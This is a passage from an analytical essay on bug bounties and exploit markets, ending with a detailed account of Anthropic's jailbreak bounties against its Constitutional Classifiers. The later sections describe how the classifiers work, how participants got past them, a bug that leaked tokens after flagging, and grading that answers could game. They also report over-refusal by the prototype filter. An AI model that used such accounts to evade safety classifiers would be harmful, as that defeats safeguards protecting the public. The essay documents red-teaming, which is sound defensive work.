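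The long preparation is also a strength of the contest. NTT gave attackers four pages of text and SDMI gave them three weeks, but Pwn2Own contestants can buy the product, take it apart and spend as long as they like on it. A real attacker would also do this work in advance, so the victim would have only the few minutes seen on stage to notice anything.

But a fixed date gives researchers a reason to withhold the flaws they find until the contest, as Miller did. Meanwhile, users remain exposed, and someone else may discover the same flaw. Google gave this as a reason for ending Pwnium as an annual event in February 2015. It merged the contest into its standing bounty, which accepted full exploits year-round.

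## Vendor bug bounties: Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple

Google's standing bounty, which absorbed Pwnium in 2015, follows a model that Netscape introduced twenty years earlier. In September 1995 two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed that outsiders could predict the random numbers behind the Netscape browser's encryption. In October, Netscape offered cash to anyone who found a security flaw in the beta of its next browser. Few companies copied the idea, but in August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which had inherited Netscape's code, began paying $500 for each serious flaw in its software. Google started paying for flaws in Chrome in January 2010 and for flaws in its websites that November.

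Microsoft did not offer bug bounties until June 2013. Its first offers included up to $100,000 for a new technique to bypass the defences built into Windows, since one technique can make many different flaws exploitable. Apple started an invitation-only programme in 2016 and opened it to everyone in 2020, with a top reward of $1 million.

### From report to payment

A bounty's published rules start with its scope and usually include a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Researchers have good reason to want that promise in writing, given the legal threats against Felten's team.

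When a report arrives, the company's engineers triage it by trying to reproduce the flaw, judging its severity and passing it to the team responsible for the product. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Google, with which all six authors were affiliated. Most reports there do not lead to any bug. A single report can also lead to several bugs, and the engineers merge those that turn out to have the same cause.

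Two researchers often find the same flaw independently, and companies normally pay only one of them. Apple pays whoever sends the first complete report, with a clear explanation and a reliable way to reproduce the flaw, even if somebody else sent a vaguer one earlier. A researcher can therefore spend a month on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else's report arrived a day earlier.

Google bases each payment on a reward table, which sets amounts by the importance tier of the affected system and the kind of access the flaw gives. Reviewers then raise or lower the payment for the quality of the report and for anything that would limit a real attack. The table lists maximums, and the average payment is far lower.

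Researchers also have to keep a flaw secret until the company releases a fix. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, but its guidelines set no date after which a researcher may publish and still collect the bounty. ZDI publishes once its own deadline has passed, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw, so a slow company is more likely to have an unfixed flaw published by ZDI than by a researcher in its own bounty program.

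Many AI companies have no channel for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) was in scope 90% of the time, prompt injection 71% and jailbreaks only 27%.

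### Scoring severity

Software companies often grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the standard.

The score adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker complete control of one machine. Version 3.1 of the standard, which is still in wide use, handles it like this:

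1. The attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the machine down. Each of these total losses has a weight of 0.56, and the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87.
2. Anyone on the internet can attack (0.85) without special conditions (0.77), without an account (0.85) and without any action by the victim (0.85). The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89.
3. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical flaw.

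If the victim has to click on something, the last factor in step 2 drops to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, which is High. If the attacker needs to have the machine in hand, the first factor drops from 0.85 to 0.2 and the score to 6.8, which is Medium. (Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table but kept the scale.)

CVSS helps a company decide what to fix first. Its scores reflect how hard an attack is to carry out but not how hard the flaw was to find, so they are no guide to pricing a researcher's effort. A researcher might find a flaw scored 9.8 in an afternoon and spend a year finding one scored 6.8. CVSS also doesn't fit jailbreaks, which is why CNAS and others have proposed separate scales for them.

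### Apple's price list

In October 2025 Apple announced a redesign of its bounty, effective that November. It had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. Apple explained that the only system-level attacks on iPhones it had seen in real use came from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and has historically been the work of attackers linked to governments. The new rewards favour complete attacks of that kind.

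| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Over the network, with no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
| Over the network, after one click | $250,000 | $1 million |
| By radio, from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| On a locked device in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| From a malicious app to the core of the system | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Apple adds 50% to the reward for a flaw in new code that is still in public testing, where Apple can fix it before most users receive the code. It adds 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who expect targeted attacks. An attack that did both would earn both bonuses, raising the top reward to $5 million, and Apple can add more at its discretion.

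Incomplete attacks earn much less. Apple's published table lists a maximum reward of $10,000 for using a malicious web page to run code inside Safari's page-handling process, $300,000 for also escaping the sandbox, and $1 million for also taking over the kernel, the core of the operating system. HP's researchers argued in 2012 that sandbox escapes were worth far more than the rest of a browser exploit, and in Apple's table, adding one now raises the maximum reward 30-fold.

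Apple attributed the increases partly to its new defences, which make working exploits harder to develop. That is plausible, but the reward for a one-click attack quadrupled while the reward for an attack requiring no click only doubled, and one-click attacks probably didn't become harder that much faster. Apple also set rewards according to which attacks it most wanted reported. It said it was reducing rewards for attacks it seldom sees in practice.

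### Target flags

Disputes over rewards are often about how much an attacker could do with a flaw. A researcher may have made a program crash and believe that an attacker could use the crash to gain full control, while the company's engineers disagree. Apple's target flags, named after the flags that players capture in hacking competitions, are meant to settle such disputes.

In the documentation, Apple describes two kinds. For the main one, the operating system picks random numbers when the device starts and stores them where any program can read them. To prove control over another program, the researcher's exploit has to make that program use the numbers. There are three levels:

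- The exploit puts one of the random numbers into the program's registers, the small stores in which the processor holds the values it is working on.
- It makes the program read or write at the memory address that another of the numbers specifies.
- It makes the program jump to that address as if to run code there, which shows that the attacker could run code of their own.

The program then crashes, and the crash log contains the number. The number is random, so it is very unlikely to appear there by accident. The other kind of flag is an extra entry in the database that records which apps may use private data such as photos. The entry grants no permissions, but a standard command shows whether someone has altered it.

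Each flag corresponds to a level of control, which determines the reward. A researcher who captures a flag gets a reward decision as soon as Apple confirms it, without waiting for the fix. A researcher who can prove one part of a longer attack may also claim a reward for that part immediately, then submit the complete attack for a higher reward if Apple has not yet released the fix.

Target flags leave the judge less discretion than a written report does, and they test every entry the same way, as SDMI's oracles were supposed to. But they exist only for some categories, and Apple still decides whether a crash is plausibly exploitable in a real attack. Only Apple and the researcher see the log, so the public has to rely on Apple for the number of flags captured.

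The flags also don't help a researcher whose report Apple considers out of scope. One reaction in *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* was that the major change would be for Apple to pay the people who submitted bugs.

### What Google got for tripling its rewards

Companies usually change their rewards without reporting the effects, but Google is an exception. In July 2024 it raised the maximum reward for the most important systems in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, the first substantial change since 2013. It did not change the rewards for the lowest tier. Wang and colleagues compared the flaws reported before and after the change, using data from January 2023 to December 2024 on 957 separate bugs from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes that had not changed their reward tables, with 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

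The number of bugs rose by about 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 a month. In the comparison programmes it rose by 11%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The authors measured how strongly researchers responded to the money by calculating an elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that the number of bugs rises in proportion to the payment. The number of bugs rose by 37% and the average payment by 177%, so the elasticity was about 0.2. At that rate, doubling the payment would bring in only about 20% more bugs.

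| Kind of bug | Bugs a month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

Reviewers mark reports of exceptional quality as "high merit." For bugs in the most important systems, the elasticity was 7.24. Researchers had been finding about one of these every three months, and afterwards they found more than three a month. The estimate is very uncertain because that is only about 20 bugs in half a year, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

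The extra bugs came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers, while the number of people joining each month stayed about the same. Experienced researchers also turned to more valuable targets, and the share of bugs from the second-lowest tier fell by half. The authors suggest that most participants are incidental researchers, who report what they happen to notice and care little about the size of the reward. Professionals decide where to spend their time partly based on the reward table.

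This may explain why earlier research suggested that money hardly matters. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Sridhar and Ng that covered more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne. The study estimated that security researchers responded little to higher bounties and concluded that their motives were mainly non-financial. An average over all bugs would hide a strong response among the few people who can find the rare ones.

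### How far the Google result goes

To test whether the higher rewards caused the rise after July 2024, Wang and colleagues also fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at July. For all bugs, the gap was 10 a month, but the confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no jump. For bugs in the most important systems, the gap was 2.3 a month. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time, and they call it the closest thing they have to causal evidence.

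Several other things could have affected the result. Serious flaws can take months to find, so some of the effect may have come after the six-month study period. Software changes all the time, so there may have been more flaws to find. The authors knew of no major change in rewards at rival programmes, but could not check every exploit broker. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, with its own publicity. Excluding all cloud bugs eliminated the overall increase, but not the increase in high-value bugs.

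Another weakness of the elasticities is that they use the average amount Google paid, which rises when researchers submit more valuable bugs, even if Google hasn't changed its reward tables. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% with no change to the tables. The monthly counts are therefore more trustworthy than the elasticities.

In early 2024, researchers were reporting few flaws in Google's most important systems. After Google tripled the maximum reward, they found about ten times as many. If the higher reward caused the increase, skilled people could have found such flaws earlier but were doing other things. In that case, the low number of earlier reports did not mean that few flaws were left, and an unclaimed reward elsewhere may not mean that either.

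### What brokers pay

Researchers can also sell an exploit to a broker, who resells it to governments or to companies that work for them. Google's authors say that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, but for a much narrower selection of flaws. Brokers have advertised higher prices than vendors for the most valuable phone attacks. In 2019, Zerodium offered $2 million for a remote attack on an iPhone, twice Apple's maximum at the time. The broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for one in 2024, and a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million in 2023.

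Apple's new maximum narrows its gap with Crowdfense's prices to a factor of about three. The Stack's *Apple boosts top bug bounty to record $2m* interprets the increase as an attempt to win over researchers who might otherwise sell through brokers. Apple may not have to match the brokers' prices, because a seller to a broker usually has to stay silent indefinitely, cannot build a reputation on the work, and may not know who will use the exploit. Some researchers would also refuse to sell to a spyware company at any price.

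Brokers advertise these prices, but outsiders cannot see how often they pay them. Prices in criminal markets seem to be lower than the brokers' prices. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Luca Allodi that found underground exploit prices comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. A criminal can make money from a publicly known flaw if enough victims have not installed the fix, whereas an intelligence agency may need a flaw that nobody else knows about.

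A company can infer less from an unclaimed top reward because brokers also buy exploits. In its 2025 announcement, Apple mentioned several payments of $500,000 but none of $1 million, the maximum until then. Apple also acknowledged that spyware makers were using sophisticated chains of exploits against iPhones. The owners of those exploits preferred to use or sell them rather than report them to Apple.

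### Cheap reports and cheap discoveries

AI disrupted these prices in 2025 and 2026 because it let people with no security knowledge produce convincing reports of nonexistent flaws and also helped people find real ones.

The open-source program curl transfers data over the internet and is part of a vast number of devices. The project started a bug bounty in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg credited the bounty with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,200 each, but he closed it on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems in bad faith. A volunteer may need hours to be sure that a report is false, even when sending it took almost no effort.

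According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that uses donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software, paused payouts because people were finding too many real flaws. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them had shifted. Paying people to find another flaw does not make a project safer if it already has more confirmed flaws than its volunteers can repair. Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* announced that the project, which makes widely used server software, would still accept reports but could no longer pay for them because it had no money of its own for rewards. Google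 stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its open-source bounty at about the same time.

Commercial companies kept their bounties but became choosier about whose reports they would read. Oyama and colleagues list many of the new rules. After its queue grew by 334% in three weeks, Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, announced permanent bans for people who submit reports in bulk. Immunefi limited new researchers to one report a day until they had earned a reward, and Cantina asked for a deposit that it keeps if a report is spam. Apple may ignore a researcher for 180 days after repeated invalid reports, including AI findings that the sender has not checked. It exempts anyone who captures a target flag, because a captured flag is quick to check and hard to fake.

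### Two prices for the same flaw

GitHub, which hosts software projects, also changed its bug bounty rewards. Its *Next chapter* (2026) set out separate reward tables, effective from 27 July 2026, for the public and for an invitation-only group of researchers.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
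| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

To qualify for the higher rewards, a researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings. People without a good record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to establish one. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) notes that GitHub had previously paid the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, and that the new rates cut public rewards by at least half at every level.

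GitHub now pays an uninvited researcher a third of what it pays an invited one for a critical flaw, although the flaw is equally dangerous whoever finds it. The higher rate rewards reliability, because GitHub's engineers waste less time on reports from people who have been right before. This change in payment policy would make GitHub look suddenly much less secure to anyone who judged its security by its public rewards, even though its security had not changed.

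OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional critical flaws, which OpenAI had raised from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, did not change, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Some bonuses reward well-documented reports, and others depend on the researcher's standing in a five-level loyalty scheme.

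OpenAI also uses its models to search its own systems for bugs, and in the same week it announced another round of these searches with Cathedral, an outside security company. Bounty hunters therefore have to find what the searches missed, which may be one reason for paying them more. Like GitHub, OpenAI pays extra for a good record, so the two companies disagree less than one would think from the headline figures.

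These rewards cover flaws in OpenAI's software, not jailbreaks. When the company launched the bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to $20k for finding security flaws*). It opened a separate public bounty for misuse and safety risks in March 2026.

### Who pays for stricter rules

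Rules against bad reports also burden good researchers. Oyama and colleagues modelled this trade-off mathematically, with researchers and criminals racing to find the same severe flaws (those rated High or Critical on the CVSS scale). In their model, researchers join a programme until the expected gain from taking part just covers the effort of complying with its rules. Stricter rules therefore drive some researchers away, which leaves the company with fewer reports to read. But criminals find more flaws first, because they never file reports and so the rules don't slow them down.

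In the model's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs the company nothing, the stricter rules raise its total losses by 9%, from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. As the cost of reading reports grows, this increase shrinks to almost nothing, and beyond a certain point the company gains from the rules. That point is higher for companies that would lose more from a break-in.

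The model's units for the reading burden have no real-world equivalent, so no company can look up which side of the line it is on. In the model, the number of reports also rises in proportion to experts' effort, but most of the AI-written reports came from people who were not experts. Rules that stopped only those people would do less harm than the model predicts. Still, the model gives a reason why curl, with a few volunteers to read everything, and a large company with a paid security team might sensibly make opposite decisions.

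### Improvement without a certificate

Schneier argued in *Bug Bounties Are Not Security* (2005) that a bounty is a reasonable addition to a company's own security work but no substitute for it. He borrowed a comparison from Moshe Yudkowsky, who imagined a firm that replaces its delivery trucks by throwing packages into the street and rewarding anyone who delivers one. Some packages would arrive, but the firm would not be running a delivery service.

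The 87 flaws repaired through curl's bounty made the software better, but the repairs did not show how many flaws remained. Trends in the number of reports do not show this either, because a drop may mean that the software has improved, that the rewards are too low or that the company has made it harder for newcomers to take part. GitHub will probably receive fewer reports after July 2026 for the last two reasons, whether or not its code improves.

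Defenders of bounties can reply that prices are informative even if bug counts are not. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a program's strength by the reward at which somebody first reports a new flaw. If a company offers $10,000, receives no reports, and raises the offer in steps until somebody reports a flaw at $50,000, customers learn roughly what a flaw costs. They could compare that price with the price of a flaw in a rival product, or with the value of what they are protecting.

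The broker market offers some support for this idea. In May 2020 Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because too many people were offering them. This was evidence of weak iPhone security that a count of Apple's own payments would not have revealed. By the same reasoning, the rise in advertised prices from $2 million in 2019 to at least $5 million in 2024 suggests that such attacks had become scarcer. But prices also rise when more buyers enter the market, and governments' demand for spyware may have grown faster than Apple's defences improved.

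Bounty prices, like the prizes at Pwn2Own, are harder to interpret than broker prices because the sponsor sets them. They would be much better evidence if companies also published how many valid reports they received at each level of reward, as Google's researchers did for one change in one programme. Apple took a step in this direction in 2025, when it disclosed that nobody had ever shown it a complete way around Gatekeeper, which checks the apps people download to a Mac, or a way to gain broad access to other people's iCloud accounts. It now offers $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. If both rewards are still unclaimed after some years in which AI has made it easier to search for flaws, that will be stronger evidence for Gatekeeper's security than the lack of reports before 2025. The same may not be true of the iCloud reward, because anyone who could read other people's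 accounts would have no trouble finding a buyer at more than $1 million.

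## Anthropic's classifier challenges, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2023 software bounty excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, by contrast, offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a universal jailbreak that worked against safeguards the company had not yet released.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes an attacker who has basic scientific training, wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and needs help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The report acknowledges that the safeguards give less protection against someone who needs only a little help.

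### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. Staff first write a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic translates them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks to add variety. The classifiers learn from these examples, so staff can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

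The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request. The other updated its estimate of the answer's danger with each new word or part of a word the model wrote, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

### The invited bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the results of the first bounty, which ran for two months. Anthropic received 800 applications, scored them with its Claude 3 Opus model, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and encountered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. They tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, and the payment rose with the number of questions answered.

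Somebody had to decide whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic gave most of this work to language models:

1. A model without safeguards answered each question several times.
2. A model turned the details that kept recurring in those answers into a checklist.
3. A grading model counted how many items on the checklist appeared in a participant's answer.
4. The answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average unguarded answer.

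Participants then learned which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once.

Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28 that were invalid, off-topic or out of date. None of the remaining 85 passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

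Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers matched the grading checklist but would not have helped anyone carry out the task. They concluded that the grading had been easier to beat than the classifiers. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a software error had let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the error rather than the classifiers and did not count the report. Excluding it made sense for research on classifiers, but the error would have helped a real attacker just as much as a classifier flaw. The August announcement had defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model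 to answer a set number of harmful questions, regardless of why it worked. By May 2025, Anthropic had accepted that jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures were legitimate vulnerabilities.

Unlike Telegram, Anthropic estimated how much work the attackers had done. Sharma and colleagues counted the periods in which each participant had sent at least one request, and used 69 participants' own reports of their hours to choose the length of those periods. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes a figure near the low end, "over 3,000 hours", but even that could be too high because participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey.

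The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. It also used a lot of computing, because both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. Anthropic acknowledged the heavy computing use but gave no figure. The bounty had shown that skilled people struggled to get past this filter, but not how they would do against one that customers could tolerate.

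### Fewer refusals, and an automated test

Anthropic then added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, trained the classifiers on more data, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They raised computing costs by 23.7%.

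The fall from 44% overstates the improvement, because the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the original, broader set of rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. Chemists would also have noticed the chemical-weapons version more than other users did, because it blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in a difficult graduate-level test, though only 1.5% in an easier one.

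Anthropic tested the new version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of them, and the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. The pass mark, a quarter of the items on the checklist, was lower than in the bounty. No single way of rewriting the prompts produced answers to all ten test questions.

This was a large improvement, but the prompts were fixed. A person whose request is blocked will try something else, and may keep trying for days. Anthropic had also written the attacks itself and used its own collection of jailbreak prompts to set the thresholds.

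### The public demonstration

On 3 February 2025, the day it announced these results, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question, and ran until 10 February. Anthropic offered no prizes at first, but on 5 February it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not change the classifiers during the week.

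Claude graded the answers automatically by comparing them with those of an unguarded model. The passing standard was uneven. Participants needed 4 points both on a question where the unguarded model averaged 9.6 and on one where it averaged 4.4. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth level, apparently because of their content. Most of the people affected tried again. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome without these faults, and regraded the two people who had stopped one level short of the end.

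Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic then decided which of their methods were universal under the contest guidelines:

| Entrant | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Universal |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline, because some questions needed substantial changes |
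| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels, but not universal |
| Andres Aldana | Passed all eight levels, but not universal |

The announced prizes came to $30,000, but Anthropic chose to reward the other two entrants as well, for a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total and description of the four results, but HackerOne was Anthropic's partner in the contest, so this is not independent confirmation.

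Both companies reported 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic estimated 3,700 hours of work. The participant count seems too low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, and its safeguards report describes the 339 as people who had got past the classifiers on the first question. The count apparently leaves out anyone who tried and never passed a level, so the success rate among all participants was lower than four in 339.

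Anthropic estimated that each successful entrant in the contest needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. At the $125 an hour that Schneier used in 1998, the average attack would cost $6,250, which anyone seriously trying to build a weapon could easily afford.

Anthropic argued that a real attack would be harder. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Everyone who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic could also have spotted and blocked people who kept setting off the classifiers. But if the jailbreak then becomes public, only the first attacker has to spend the 50 hours.

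The successful answers were also less detailed than an unguarded model's, scoring about 69% as much on average across the eight questions. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the successful answers scored slightly better. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the scores do not measure how much detail they could have obtained.

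### The bounty before Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic offered researchers up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak of an updated set of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The programme closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them but could not rule it out. At first, the classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

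On the day of the release, Anthropic disclosed only that its bounty and other tests had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had remedies for all of them. Eight months later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported four jailbreaks that got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer all eight target questions despite its classifiers. By participants' own estimates, finding one took 27 hours on average. The paper does not name the programme, but the model and the type of classifier match those in the May bounty.

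Anthropic's shorter summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. It may be referring to the February demonstration, where one entrant met the definition of a universal jailbreak, but the accompanying paper describes the system with four universal jailbreaks as "last-generation".

Anthropic also tried to measure how much help a successful jailbreak gives. In a preliminary trial, 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight used only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the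 internet-only group.

A trial with eight people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might do less damage to the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues later measured this damage on a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but its score fell to 32% under one attack and only to 49% under another. The researchers expected attackers to find methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

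After the release, the May programme became a standing bounty on Opus 4, still by invitation, with rewards from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled researcher $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public websites, and hired firms to watch black markets for them. It planned to monitor prices because, if jailbreaks were selling for more than the bounty paid, it would have the same problem Apple has with exploit brokers. A later Anthropic Risk Report still lists the bounty among the company's safeguards, and in 2026 Anthropic ran a bounty on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

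### The results of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of the system. The second replaced the separate classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request. The third added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, so the more compute-intensive one checked only about a tenth of the traffic. The fourth begins with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

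| System | Model guarded | Requests by attackers | Attacks that answered at least six of eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

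An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from the model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. After 30 hours of work, they found one technique that got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. Nobody found one that got answers to all eight.

Anthropic summarised this as "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". That is true if "universal" means all eight questions, which was also the test in the February demonstration. But a footnote in the 2026 paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. A technique that gets answers to six of the eight would seem to qualify, so the summary may not hold under that definition, though the result is still good.

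The third system provides the best evidence that an unclaimed prize does not rule out a universal jailbreak. Its bounty participants sent 569,000 requests without finding a technique that got the system to answer all eight questions. In another footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not report a comparable outside attempt on the final system, which received the fewest requests of the four and fewer hours of attack than either the first bounty or the February demonstration.

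The table is also only a rough guide to progress because the rules changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It added 5% for each especially detailed answer. It also cut the rewards for techniques that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report them. Some systems were beaten only once or twice, so luck could account for much of the difference between systems.

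The reductions in computing and refusals are clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the final system at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the version it announced in February 2025. The refusal rate was 0.05% of traffic during a month in which Anthropic ran the classifiers in the background on real conversations. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing this rate with the 0.38% from its original research. Compared with the first system in the table, the drop was about a third, and the two systems in between had refused slightly less.

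### What Anthropic promised in advance

Unlike the prizes, the decision to release a model had no reasonably clear failure condition. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force required Anthropic to test its safeguards and show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract seriously dangerous information. According to a footnote, which Anthropic reprints, the policy sets no number of hours, level of access or pass mark for these tests because the right threshold depends on how well the company can detect and fix jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak in a bounty therefore could not, on its own, prove that the safeguards had failed the policy's test.

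The policy also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The safeguards report comes closest to this with a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which allows for up to 73 days a year. If they were available far more often, Anthropic would "consider costly remediations".

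Unlike most safeguard claims, this forecast could in principle be proved wrong. Outsiders would find this hard in practice, because people can disagree about which jailbreaks are highly effective and Anthropic has the best information about when each one stopped working. The forecast also excludes jailbreaks that researchers report privately through the bounty.

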